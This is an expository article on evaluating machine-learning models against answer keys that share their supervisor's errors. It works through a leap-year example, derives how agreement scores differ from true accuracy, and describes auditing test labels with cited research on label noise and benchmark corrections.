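# Evaluating models beyond their supervisor when the test labels share its errors

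## Why a better answer can be marked wrong

Evaluators usually score a machine-learning model by giving it new problems and measuring the share of its answers that match an answer key. The key often comes from the same source as the model's training labels, either people or an older model that stands in for them. This does little harm on easy problems, because the source gets nearly all of them right. On hard problems the source makes mistakes, and a model that has surpassed it is marked wrong whenever the model's answer is right and the key is wrong.

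This matters most to someone who wants to know whether a model has surpassed the people who taught it. A low score on hard problems may come from a weak model or from a strong model graded against an answer key that contains errors, and the score looks the same in both cases.

### Eight leap years

Suppose a clerk has to identify leap years and believes that every year divisible by four is one. In the Gregorian calendar, a year ending in 00 is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, so 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not. The clerk's rule still gives the right answer for every year from 1901 to 2099.

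The clerk labels all 199 of those years, and two models train on the labels until they reproduce every one. One model learns the calendar's rule and the other learns the clerk's. The labels fit both rules equally well, so the difference must come from what each model brought to the training. The labels may prompt a language model that has already read about the calendar to use what it knows. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) hope for this effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, where they train large language models on the labels of much smaller ones. The weak labeller would only have to draw out knowledge that the stronger model already has, rather than teach it the task.

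Now the clerk writes a harder test, with years outside the training range, and fills in the key by dividing by four.

| Year | Calendar | Clerk's key | Model with the calendar's rule | Mark | Model with the clerk's rule | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 | leap | leap | leap | 1 | leap | 1 |
| 1800 | common | leap | common | 0 | leap | 1 |
| 1900 | common | leap | common | 0 | leap | 1 |
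| 2100 | common | leap | common | 0 | leap | 1 |
| 2150 | common | common | common | 1 | common | 1 |
| 2200 | common | leap | common | 0 | leap | 1 |
| 2300 | common | leap | common | 0 | leap | 1 |
| 2400 | leap | leap | leap | 1 | leap | 1 |

The model that applies the full leap-year rule scores 3 out of 8, while the model that only checks whether the year is divisible by four scores 8 out of 8. Correct labels would reverse these scores. An easier test wouldn't fix the ranking, because both models score 100% on years between 1901 and 2099. Only hard problems can distinguish the models, and the label errors on those problems put the worse model first.

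The clerk is the *supervisor*, meaning the person, group or model whose labels train the *student*, the model under test. The eight years are the *hard set*, the test problems on which the supervisor is often wrong. "Hard" means hard for the supervisor. Burns and colleagues warn that chess puzzles rated by human difficulty can be easy for people but hard for a model, or the reverse.

A *supervisor label* is the supervisor's answer, right or wrong. A *gold label* is an answer that someone has established independently of the supervisor's judgement and that the evaluator treats as correct. The almanac has one for each year. The *agreement score* is the fraction of test problems on which the student gives the supervisor's answer, and *true accuracy* is the fraction on which the student's answer is correct. The model with the calendar's rule has an agreement score of 37.5% and a true accuracy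 of 100%.

The other model is an *imitator*, a student that has learned to predict the supervisor's answers, mistakes included. It may be excellent at predicting them. In theoretical work on supervising very capable models, the imitator is called the human simulator. Burns and colleagues note that a student in 100% agreement with its supervisor has the same true accuracy as the supervisor, so a perfect score against the supervisor's answer key rules out any improvement on the supervisor.

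### New problems or a new rule

An easy training set and a hard test set can differ in their mix of problems, in the rule that turns a problem into a label, or both. Statisticians write P(X) for the distribution of the inputs (here, which years come up) and P(Y|X) for the probability of each label given the input (here, the rule that makes a year leap or common).

*Covariate shift* is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that is trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then tested only on cartoons. The pictures look different, but a cartoon cat is still labeled a cat. *Concept shift* is the opposite case, in which P(X) stays the same and P(Y|X) changes, according to a definition that *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) repeats from earlier work.

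The leap-year test contains both a covariate shift and a concept shift, which are easily confused. The move from 1901–2099 to years such as 1800 and 2300 is a covariate shift. The calendar's rules stay the same, so a student that knows them needs no new rule. The concept shift is the difference between two answer keys for the *same* eight years, the almanac's and the clerk's, which disagree on five of them. The clerk divided by four throughout, a rule that happened to give the correct answers during training.

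A test with supervisor labels measures how well the student fits the supervisor's rule. The agreement score matches true accuracy on problems where that rule is right, but where it is wrong, only answers that follow the supervisor are marked correct. A student that has learned the calendar cannot avoid this, since none of the 199 training labels shows that the clerk will go wrong in 2100. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks concept shift as the hardest kind of dataset shift for any learning system for a similar reason, because the change happens outside the learning procedure and no method is robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels.

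A low score on a hard test set can thus have two causes. The student may have failed to apply what it learned to unfamiliar problems, which is a real and common weakness. Or it may have applied the right rule and been graded against an answer key that follows a different one. Burns and colleagues found an example of the first when they trained models on easy chess puzzles with correct answers and tested them on puzzles rated 2000 or above. The models did about as well as they had without that training, or slightly worse. Because the answer key was correct, the low scores reflected a failure to generalize. Burns and colleagues make the same distinction within their own work. They class training on easy problems with correct labels as covariate shift, and their main experiments, where the supervisor makes errors, as closer to concept shift and noisy labels.

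An evaluator can test whether two labelling rules differ by comparing the supervisor's labels with labels from an independent source on the same problems. Comparing the rule for the easy problems with the rule for the hard ones does not work in the example, because no year appears in both sets and the rules therefore have no common inputs. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) argues that the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined when the two sets of inputs do not overlap.

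### Slips and shared beliefs

Random errors in the answer key make scores too low but, unlike errors a model can learn, mostly leave the order of the students intact. If a clerk knows the calendar perfectly but mistypes one label in twenty, a perfect student scores about 95% against that key. No rival can gain the lost marks by imitating the clerk's errors, because the typing slips follow no pattern.

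Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow from survey research a way to take labelling errors apart. For annotator *i*, item *j* and occasion *t*, they write the error as a sum of three terms:

error = β*ⱼ* + ρ*ᵢ* + σ*ᵢⱼₜ*

The term σ covers error from momentary slips. In one of the paper's examples, an annotator accepts the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth on one occasion and rejects it on another. The term ρ covers error that comes from the particular annotator, such as someone without medical knowledge who twice rejects a true claim about vitamin D deficiency and bone fractures. The term β covers error that comes from the item, when it is difficult or ambiguous enough to mislead careful annotators in general.

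More labels help against some of these errors but not others. If three clerks each slip independently on 10% of the years, their majority vote is wrong on only 2.8%. If all three learned at school that every fourth year is a leap year, their vote on 1900 is wrong every time, and adding thirty more clerks from the same school would make the wrong answer look better supported. In the notation above, a false belief is part of ρ if one clerk holds it and part of β if everyone in the pool does. A test key is dangerous when it contains a *shared error*, a wrong answer on which two sources agree.

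Chew and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to 500 pairs of sentences that four annotators had labelled for whether one sentence follows from the other. Errors varied more from item to item (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's log-odds scale) than from annotator to annotator (0.30) or from one occasion to the next (0.22), which is decent evidence that labelling errors have structure. But they judged correctness by the consensus of the labels themselves, so a mistake common to all four annotators would have counted as a right answer.

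The structure of the errors also affects what the student learns. Burns and colleagues built two sets of labels for the same science questions, equally accurate but wrong in different ways. In one set, the mistakes came from a simple classifier that the student could reproduce exactly; in the other, they flipped correct labels at random. Students trained on the random errors became much more accurate than their labels, while those trained on the reproducible errors barely improved on their supervisor. The second group also agreed with the supervisor more often than it was right, which means they had learned some of its mistakes. An evaluator therefore learns rather little from an error rate alone. An answer key that is 80% correct may be a nuisance or actively misleading, depending on whether its errors follow a rule.

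### Why the question has become practical

While models were clearly worse than the people who labelled their tests, mistakes in the answer key were small compared with the gap in performance, but such a gap can no longer be safely assumed. According to Head Topics' *AI Outperforms Clinicians in Predicting Heart Failure Mortality via MRI*, a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* on 2 November 2026 compared software with experienced clinicians at measuring ejection fraction, a standard measure of how well the heart pumps blood. The scans came from 27,382 patients, of whom 3,458 died during follow-up. The software's measurements predicted death slightly better than the clinicians' did.

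The researchers could find this out because they scored both the software and the clinicians by how well their readings predicted deaths. If they had scored the software by its agreement with the clinicians, it could at best have tied with them, and each of its better readings would have counted as an error. Deaths are not a perfectly neutral standard either, because doctors use ejection fraction to choose treatments. A clinician who correctly spotted a weak heart may have helped keep the patient alive, and would then look like a worse predictor of death.

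FrontierMath, a benchmark of exceptionally difficult math problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, turned out to have a bad answer key. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) puts the share of problems with errors at 42%, and its changelog lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones.

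Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports Epoch AI's finding that scores then rose across the board while the ranking of the models stayed similar. If so, the old version had been marking right answers wrong, though removing some faulty problems would also have raised scores a little. A stable ranking is roughly what one would expect if most of the errors were slips that no model shared. An evaluator has no reason to assume the errors are unshared when the same supervisor trained the student and wrote the key.

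### What the evaluator has to decide

The evaluator should first audit the supervisor's labels on the hard set, starting with the *disagreement set*, the problems on which student and supervisor answer differently. In the leap-year test, that means looking up five years instead of eight. The audit should also include some of the remaining problems, because student and supervisor may agree on a wrong answer, and comparing their answers will not reveal the error. If nearly all the labels are correct, the agreement score is close to true accuracy and the evaluator can use it.

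If the test labels share the supervisor's errors, the evaluator needs labels from a source that does not repeat them. These can come from recorded outcomes, computer-checked proofs, or an expert who knows more than the supervisor, but usually not from a colleague with the same training.

Such a source often covers only part of the hard set or gives only partial answers, so the evaluator has to estimate the model's accuracy. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, start from the observation that even the best experts each know only one narrow field. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness is not a heart disease without being able to name the illness. Under suitable assumptions, an evaluator can estimate accuracy from enough of these partial judgements, but needs more of them than full labels to reach the same precision.

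Finally, the evaluator has to decide how far the result generalizes. An almanac can confirm every answer about leap years, so a student that passes that test has shown what it was meant to show. In most subjects, gold labels exist for only some kinds of problem, and the evaluator has to argue separately that a student that was right on those problems is also right on the ones nobody can check.

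## How shared errors change scores and rankings

The effect of shared errors on a score is easiest to work out when every problem has only two possible answers, such as leap or common. There is then only one wrong answer to give, so a student and a supervisor who are both wrong always agree. When they answer the same hard set, each problem falls into one of four groups:

- Both are right.
- The student is right and the supervisor is wrong. Call this a *correction*.
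- The student is wrong and the supervisor is right. Call this a *new error*.
- Both are wrong, which with two answers is always a shared error.

When the answer key consists of supervisor labels, a model rightly gets no credit for an error the supervisor didn't make. But it also gets no credit for correcting a supervisor error, and it gets credit for repeating one. These two scoring mistakes account for the whole difference between the agreement score and true accuracy.

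### The agreement identity

Write e_S for the supervisor's error rate, e_M for the student's, and e_SM for the joint error rate, the fraction of problems on which both are wrong. Adding e_S and e_M counts the joint errors twice, so at least one of the two is wrong on a fraction e_S + e_M − e_SM of the problems. Both are right on the rest. They also agree on the joint errors, which gives

agreement score = 1 − e_S − e_M + 2e_SM

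A perfect student has e_M = e_SM = 0, so it scores 1 − e_S. A perfect imitator makes exactly the supervisor's errors, so e_M = e_SM = e_S and it scores 1. In the leap-year test, these scores are 3/8 and 8/8.

Subtracting the true accuracy, 1 − e_M, from the score leaves 2e_SM − e_S, which is the rate of shared errors minus the rate of corrections. The score therefore overstates the accuracy of a student that repeats more than half of the supervisor's errors and understates it for one that repeats fewer than half. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) derives the same relation for a model and a group of checking models, and gives an example in which a model and its checker each get two of four problems wrong, with one error in common. They agree on half the problems and the model is right on half, so the agreement rate equals the model's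 accuracy even though the checker is no better than random guessing.

### Two students

Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of a set of 1,000 hard problems. Student A is right on 95%, and its errors are independent of the supervisor's, so both are wrong on 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015 of the problems. Student A's score against the supervisor's labels is 1 − 0.30 − 0.05 + (2 × 0.015) = 0.68, or 68%.

Student B agrees with the supervisor on 95% of the problems, so it scores 95%. Its true accuracy depends on the 50 problems where they differ. It is 75% if all 50 differences are corrections and 65% if all 50 are new errors.

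| Out of 1,000 problems | Student A | Student B at best | Student B at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 665 | 700 | 650 |
| Corrections | 285 | 50 | 0 |
| New errors | 35 | 0 | 50 |
| Shared errors | 15 | 250 | 300 |
| Agreement score | 68% | 95% | 95% |
| True accuracy | 95% | 75% | 65% |

The key puts B ahead by 27 points, although A is better by at least 20. A's score is a little below the supervisor's accuracy of 70%, so an evaluator who compared the two would conclude that training had produced a slightly worse copy of the supervisor.

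### What a score leaves open

An evaluator who knows the supervisor's error rate can limit the student's without any gold labels for individual problems. Let d be the disagreement rate, which is 1 minus the agreement score. Every correction takes the student's error rate below the supervisor's, and every new error takes it above. If all the disagreements are new errors, the student's error rate is e_S + d. If they are all corrections, it is e_S − d. When d is larger than e_S they can't all be corrections, because the supervisor has not made enough errors to correct. At least d − e_S of them are then new errors, which makes d − e_S the lowest possible error rate. Together:

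|e_S − d| ≤ e_M ≤ e_S + d, with the upper bound capped at 1

When each question has only two possible answers, the upper bound is tighter once e_S + d exceeds 1. The model can make new errors only where the supervisor is right, so some of the disagreements must correct the supervisor's errors, and the bound becomes 2 − e_S − d.

For the supervisor who is right 70% of the time, the bounds work out as follows.

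| Agreement score | Lowest possible true accuracy | Highest possible true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 70% |
| 95% | 65% | 75% |
| 90% | 60% | 80% |
| 80% | 50% | 90% |
| 70% | 40% | 100% |
| 68% | 38% | 98% |
| 50% | 20% | 80% |

A score of 68% is thus compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 38% to 98%. The true accuracy is 98% if the student corrected all 300 of the supervisor's errors and made 20 of its own, and 38% if it repeated all 300 and added another 320. A high score leaves a much narrower range, because a student that rarely disagrees with the supervisor must have a similar true accuracy. The range is widest for students that often disagree with the supervisor, as any student that is far better than its supervisor must.

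Testing on more supervisor-labeled problems makes the 68% more precise but won't narrow the range, which comes from not knowing whether the model or the supervisor is right when they differ. Uncertainty about the supervisor's error rate widens the range further. If an audit has established only that e_S is between 25% and 35%, the same 68% is consistent with any accuracy from 33% to 100%. With no information about e_S, any accuracy from 0% to 100% is possible.

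Adding labellers is not enough by itself to determine the error rates, because each one adds new joint error rates to estimate. *Agreement Rate Initialized Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Ensemble Classifier Aggregation* (2018) counts 8,191 unknown rates for 13 classifiers, which is more than the number of equations the agreement data provide.

### The disagreement set decides who is better

Whether the student beats the supervisor is a narrower question than how accurate it is, and it takes less information to answer. On the problems where they agree, both are right or both are wrong, so neither gains on the other. The difference in their true accuracies is the rate of corrections minus the rate of new errors. With two answers, every disagreement is one or the other. If the student is right on a fraction p of the disagreement set, then

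student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy = d(2p − 1)

The student is better than the supervisor exactly when p is more than one half. Student A is right on 285 of its 320 disagreements, or 89%, which gives 0.32 × 0.78 = 0.25, the 25-point difference between its 95% accuracy and the supervisor's 70%. Student B has only 50 disagreements, so its accuracy can't differ from the supervisor's by more than 5 points.

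An evaluator can estimate p by drawing a random sample from the disagreement set and having someone with better knowledge grade the sample. For Student A, 50 graded disagreements would be enough to estimate the gain to within about six points either way. Absolute accuracy is harder to estimate because it also depends on e_S, and the shared errors are all among the problems on which student and supervisor agree.

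When a question has more than two possible answers, the student and supervisor can disagree and both be wrong. The student is then more accurate than the supervisor if it is right on more of their disagreements, even if that is well under half of them. On 100 disagreements, for example, the student could be right on 40, the supervisor on 25, and neither on the other 35. A student that is right on more than half of the disagreements is still certain to be more accurate.

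The identity also changes because two wrong answers may differ. If student and supervisor give the *same* wrong answer on a fraction s of their joint errors, the score is 1 − e_S − e_M + (1 + s)e_SM. The score still exceeds true accuracy by the rate of shared errors minus the rate of corrections, if only identical wrong answers count as shared.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured s for pairs of language models, using the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the one third expected from uniform guessing among three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for uniform guessing. Uniform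 guessing is a rather weak baseline, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others, and independent test-takers might pick it too. An evaluator need not care about the cause, though, because a wrong answer that matches the key earns a mark whether the student copied it or made the same mistake independently.

Kim and colleagues then used one model at a time as a judge, with its answers as the key for all the others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself and understated that of stronger ones. The weaker models gained marks for errors they shared with the judge, while the stronger ones lost marks for correct answers to questions the judge had got wrong. Judges also tended to favour models from their own provider. Stronger models are not always underrated, however. Student B at its best is more accurate than its supervisor, but its score is still 20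 points too high. Training on the supervisor's labels can produce that combination, and the leaderboard models had not been trained on the judge's labels.

### When the errors are independent

Student A's score was misleading, but with one more piece of information an evaluator could have repaired it. If the supervisor's errors fall independently of the student's, e_SM is simply e_S × e_M, and the identity becomes

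agreement score = e_S + (1 − 2e_S) × true accuracy

As long as e_S is below one half, expected scores still rank students correctly by accuracy. The evaluator can also recover a student's accuracy by subtracting e_S from the score and dividing by 1 − 2e_S. For Student A, this gives (0.68 − 0.30) / 0.40 = 0.95, which is its true accuracy.

In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove the corresponding result for two competing models. If their true accuracies differ by ε and each label is right with probability q, the expected gap in their scores is (2q − 1)ε. Labels that are 70% right therefore shrink a 10-point gap to 4 points. The better model still has the higher expected score, but detecting the difference takes more problems. Under the bound Dorner and Hardt use for a first estimate, the number required grows in proportion to 1/(2q − 1)², so this example needs about 6.25 times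 as many problems as with perfect labels.

Dorner and Hardt also show that, with a large enough budget, an evaluator who wants to find the better of two models should buy one label each for many problems instead of several labels each for fewer. This contradicts the usual advice to clean up a test's labels by majority vote. The result assumes that a labeller drawn from the pool is more likely right than wrong on each problem, and it can fail where label errors systematically favour the worse model. Dorner and Hardt call that case unusual, but it is less so in this setting, where the worse model may have learned its errors from the labeller.

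Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, give a more general guarantee. A classifier's excess risk is its error rate minus the lowest error rate any classifier could reach on the same kind of labels. If every label is wrong with the same probability ρ below one half, the excess risk on true labels is at most the excess risk on noisy labels divided by 1 − 2ρ. At 30% noise, a classifier within 2 percentage points of the best possible error rate on noisy labels is within 5 points of the best possible on true ones.

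The guarantee extends to noise that varies from problem to problem, but only if the noise stays within its limits on practically every problem, not just on average. The clerk who always calls 1900 a leap year mislabels that year with probability 1, so the guarantee fails for such a problem even if the clerk is right about 95% of all years.

Errors that are independent within each group of problems can still be correlated overall. Suppose half of the problems have the answer yes. The supervisor errs on 50% of these and on 10% of the rest, and the student errs on 9% and 1%. Their overall error rates are still 30% and 5%, as for Student A. If their errors are independent within each half, the joint error rate is 0.023, not 0.015, because both do worse on the yes problems. The score rises to 69.6%, and the rescaling formula returns 99% for a student that is right 95% of the time. *Streaming algorithms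 for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) reports that earlier work confused these two kinds of independence and got incorrect error rates as a result. Errors are correlated in the same way whenever some problems are harder than others for everyone, so an evaluator should treat full independence as a convenient special case.

The errors of a panel of labellers can also be dependent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten language models acting as judges and found an average pairwise correlation of 0.21 between their errors. By the usual formula for the variance of an average, ten judges with that correlation provide about as much information as three and a half independent ones. In up to 28% of the comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only if the analysis ignored the shared errors. The dependence was stronger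 among the most accurate judges, including judges from different providers, which fits what Kim and colleagues found on the leaderboards.

### When the ranking reverses

The departure from independence can be written as one extra term. Let κ = e_SM − e_S × e_M, the amount by which joint errors exceed what independence predicts. Then

agreement score = e_S + (1 − 2e_S) × true accuracy + 2κ

*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves a lemma of this kind, in which the extra term is the covariance between the model's probability of being right on a problem and the label's probability of being wrong. This covariance is zero when the label noise is uniform. A student that is most accurate on the problems where the labels are least accurate has a negative κ and scores lower than it would if its errors were independent of the label errors.

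For Student A, κ is zero. For Student B at its best, it is 0.25 − 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.175, which adds 35 points to the score. An evaluator who applies the rescaling formula to B anyway gets an accuracy of 162.5%. An impossible value like this rules out independent errors, because no student can have an expected score above 1 − e_S under independence. By the identity, any student that does exceed 1 − e_S shares more than half of its own errors with the supervisor.

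However, a plausible rescaled score can still be wrong. Rescaling raises every student's score of 68% to 95%, including that of the student that is right only 38% of the time.

The gap between two students' scores is (1 − 2e_S) times the gap in their accuracies, plus twice the gap in their κ. The ranking reverses when the second term favors the less accurate student and is larger than the first. When A is compared with B at its best, true accuracy favors A by 0.40 × 20 = 8 points and the shared errors favor B by 35, so B scores 27 points higher.

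Dorner and Hardt also look at this problem by problem. Only the problems on which the two students give different answers affect their ranking. Let u be the fraction of problems on which only the better student is right, and q_b the fraction of those that have a correct label. Let v and q_w be the same for the worse student. The expected gap in favour of the better student is

(2q_b − 1)u − (2q_w − 1)v

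Suppose that A's errors are also independent of B's. Then only A is right on about 238 of the 1,000 problems. The supervisor is wrong on all of them, so q_b is 0 and B gets the mark for each one. Dorner and Hardt exclude this extreme case by assuming that q_b and q_w are both above one half, but the ranking can reverse even under that assumption. Suppose that only the better student is right on 100 problems, where 55% of the labels are correct, and only the worse student is right on another 80, where 95% of the labels are correct. The better student gets 55 marks on the first set and 4 on the second, while the worse student gets 45 and 76. The worse student therefore ranks higher, with 121 marks to 59.

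### When a wrong label hurts everyone equally

In defence of its own test, *BigO(Bench)* (Chambon, Roziere and colleagues, 2025) makes a good argument that evaluators worry too much about label errors when they only want a ranking. The test asks language models how a program's running time or memory use grows with the size of its input. The labels come from an automatic procedure that runs each program and fits curves to the measurements. They matched human annotations on 84% of a sample for time and 82% for memory, so a difference of a few points between two models might seem meaningless.

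Chambon and colleagues reply that "a wrong label is wrong for every model at once". If two strong models both answer a mislabelled problem correctly, both lose the mark, and the difference between their scores doesn't change. Reading a 16% error rate as 16 points of uncertainty about that difference assumes that each model is scored against its own set of bad labels.

They tested this by corrupting labels on purpose. When they changed 15% of the time labels at random, every model lost between 13.7% and 14.3% of its score, and none of the 45 pairs of models changed places. They repeated the test with memory labels, with errors that always moved a label one step up or one step down, and with a second task in which the models write the programs. In eleven of the twelve settings, at most 3 of the 45 or 66 pairs changed places. The difference between two models' scores was 1.8 to 3 times as variable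 when each model had a separately corrupted key as when all models shared one.

This is solid evidence about errors unrelated to the models' own mistakes. Such errors leave κ near zero for every model, so the ranking should hold. Chambon and colleagues call an error "shared" when every model is scored against the same faulty label. That differs from a student and the key agreeing on a wrong answer, which most of their corruptions did not test.

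In one setting, moving 15% of the memory labels one step down, for example from memory that grows in proportion to the input to memory that stays constant, reversed the order of 9 of the 66 pairs of models. Llama 4 Scout, a model from Meta, gained 5%, while the other eleven models' scores all fell. Llama 4 Scout often underestimated memory use, and 59.7% of its wrong answers were exactly one step too low, so many of them matched the altered labels. Scores in the middle of the ranking were already close, which made the order easier to change, but label errors in the same direction as one model's errors were enough to change it.

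Chambon and colleagues' main condition is that none of the models they ranked had trained on the automatic labels, so none could have learned the procedure's systematic errors. A student under a supervisor has trained on such labels, and the argument fails if one student has learned more of the errors than another. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) found in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* that when label errors are common, practitioners who use the original labels are more likely to choose a model that is not the best by corrected labels. According to Chambon and colleagues' summary of that work, this happened because larger models had reproduced more of the systematic errors in their training data.

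The argument may still help compare two students trained on the same labels in nearly the same way, if there is reason to think they picked up the supervisor's errors to about the same extent. It doesn't help compare a student with the supervisor, which scores 100% because the test labels are its own. It also doesn't correct absolute scores, which fall by the full effect of the errors even when the ranking is unchanged.

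### The same errors in training and validation

In *The Achilles' Heel of AI*, Cook and Klawa (2025) added the same artificial errors, at several rates, to a labelled training set and to the validation set, the data that developers hold back to check progress. They report that models seemed to perform well even when up to 25% of the labels were wrong.

The result is consistent with the arithmetic, since a model that reproduced every error in a set with 25% wrong labels would score 100% but be right on 75%. But the experiment is very weak evidence. Cook and Klawa do not say which dataset or model they used, what pattern the errors followed, or how many times they ran the experiment. They state that true performance fell but give no scores on correct labels, so the size of the distortion is unknown.

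The most important missing detail is the pattern of the errors. If they had been random, like the clerk's typing slips, even a perfect model would have scored only about 75%, so a score well above that requires errors that follow a rule. Cook and Klawa call their errors systematic, which suggests that they followed one, but the experiment by Burns and colleagues is much better evidence that students learn such errors. A developer who splits one supervisor's labels into a training set and a validation set gets the same kinds of errors in both by default. Using a larger validation set would only give a more precise estimate of the inflated score.

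## Auditing the test labels

No score against a suspect answer key can show whether the key is wrong, so someone has to examine the labels themselves. An audit for shared errors has five steps:

1. Trace who or what produced each test label.
2. List everything the test labels have in common with the training labels, such as annotators, written guidelines, textbooks or models.
3. Regrade a random sample of the test by a route that does not depend on the supervisor.
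4. Estimate the error rate separately for easy and hard problems.
5. On the problems with wrong labels, count how often each student repeats the wrong answer and how often it gives the right one.

### Where the labels came from

How a label was made affects which errors it is likely to contain. To build ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, researchers typed class names into image search engines and then asked paid workers whether each result showed the named thing. The workers only confirmed or rejected that name. If most people confuse two species of beetle, multiple workers are likely to approve the same wrong photograph.

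Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller traced the labels of ten well-known datasets in this way in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. In IMDB's film reviews, the label comes from the reviewer's own rating out of ten, so nobody had to judge the text. In MNIST and QuickDraw, the label is what the person was told to write or draw. Census employees and students copied digits onto a form for MNIST, and players of an online game drew a named object for QuickDraw. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 0.15% of the labels are wrong in MNIST and about 10% in QuickDraw. Labels that originate in the same way can therefore differ a lot in quality, so tracing them doesn't replace counting the errors.

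A label attributed to a person may have come from a language model. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, hired crowd workers to check whether one text was factually consistent with another. They disabled right-clicking and copying on the task page because earlier studies had found crowd workers using chatbots for such tasks. They still rejected 49% of the submissions, many because the worker's explanation was meaningless or copied from the text. An evaluator who overlooks this could mistake test labels for independent human judgement when they came from the same model that labelled the training data.

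Hiring separate annotators for the training and test sets does not help if both teams follow the same faulty guideline. The evaluator should write down specific mistakes that could be in both sets, such as treating every fourth year as a leap year, then look for a regrader who wouldn't make them.

### Regrading a random sample

*SALUS* (2026) describes a random regrade of BIRD, a test in which models translate questions into database queries. Reviewers drew 200 of the 1,534 tasks in its development set at random, checked each by hand and found 68 faulty ones, or 34%, with a margin of error of 6 to 7 percentage points. BIRD's own team had published an update in November 2025 after a manual review, but it had changed only 21 of the 68 faulty tasks, so evaluators shouldn't assume that a maintained benchmark is free of errors.

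Even if a regrader finds no errors in a sample of 60 problems, the true error rate could be as high as 5%.

The regrader should work out each answer without seeing the key or the student's answer. Otherwise the regrade can replace one error with another. Northcutt and colleagues showed workers an image with two labels, the original and a model's suggestion, in random order. The workers could choose either, both or neither. For one image labeled "tick", the model suggested "scorpion" and the workers chose "scorpion", but the animal was a camel spider. Experts who reviewed the same suspect images spent 67 seconds on each, compared with 5 for the workers. They found about as many errors, but accepted the model's suggestion for 18% of the images, compared with 25% for the workers.

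Agreement among regraders doesn't guarantee that a label is correct. Nahum and colleagues had three crowd workers judge each pair of texts. Of the pairs that all three called consistent, 38% were inconsistent according to both the original labels and the experts' corrected labels. The workers had probably all missed the same small contradictions.

A test can have a low overall rate of label errors even when many of the labels on its hard problems are wrong. Suppose 1% of the labels are wrong on 800 easy problems and 30% are wrong on 200 hard ones. The overall error rate is 6.8%, but 60 of the 68 wrong labels are on the hard problems, where a student could outperform its supervisor. A random sample of 200 problems would include only about 40 hard ones, and the estimated error rate for those would be uncertain by 14 percentage points either way. Sampling 100 from each group reduces this to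 9 points, and the evaluator can still estimate the overall rate by weighting each group's error rate by its share of the test.

Difficulty has to be measured by something other than the models' scores against the answer key. Strong models are marked wrong when they answer mislabelled problems correctly, so sorting by failure rate would move those problems into the hard group and exaggerate the label error rate there. Using the time experts need, or the problem writer's difficulty rating, avoids this.

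FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI corrected in June 2026, has such ratings. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists changes by tier, and the 42% of problems with errors divides fairly evenly:

| | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |

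The hardest problems were therefore no more likely to have a known error, though their errors may be harder to find. But Epoch AI removed a larger share of them, 14% of the Tier 4 problems compared with less than 2% of the others. Removing problems changes what a test measures, so an evaluator who removes any should report scores on the remaining problems under both the old and the new key. Otherwise nobody can tell how much of a rise in scores comes from better labels and how much from an easier test.

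### Students on the mislabelled problems

The last step of the audit shows whether the errors are shared. A student's score exceeds its true accuracy by the rate of shared errors minus the rate of corrections, and an evaluator can count both on the mislabelled problems. Let *e* be the fraction of labels that are wrong. Among those problems, let *m* be the share on which the student matches the wrong label and *r* the share on which it is right. Then, for any number of possible answers,

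score − true accuracy = e(m − r)

If the audit finds that 30% of the labels are wrong, and the student repeats the wrong answer on 80% of those and is right on the other 20%, its score is 18 points too high. It gains 24 points for wrong answers that match the labels and loses 6 for right answers that don't.

The study by Northcutt and colleagues from 2021 is the standard example of this comparison. Its models are image classifiers that are now of mostly historical interest, but few later studies compare so many models on labels that people have corrected. They first used a method called confident learning to find suspicious labels in the ten test sets:

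- A model estimates, for each item, the probability of every class. Its training excludes that item's own label.
- Each class gets a threshold, which is the model's average probability for that class on the items that carry its label.
- If an item labelled "cheetah" exceeds the threshold for "tiger", the method counts it as a probable tiger.
- These counts give an estimate of how many labels are wrong, and the method flags that number of items, starting with those where the model most strongly prefers another class.

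Five crowd workers then checked each flagged item, except in the two largest datasets, where they checked a sample. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers supported it. On average across the datasets, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong by this standard, which put the average error rate at at least 3.3%. In ImageNet, the method flagged 5,440 of 50,000 images, and the workers confirmed errors in 2,916, about 6% of the full set.

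Confident learning finds labels that conflict with the pattern of the other labels, so it misses errors that are part of the pattern. A model trained on the clerk's leap-year labels would confidently predict "leap" for 1900, matching the clerk's error, so the method would flag nothing.

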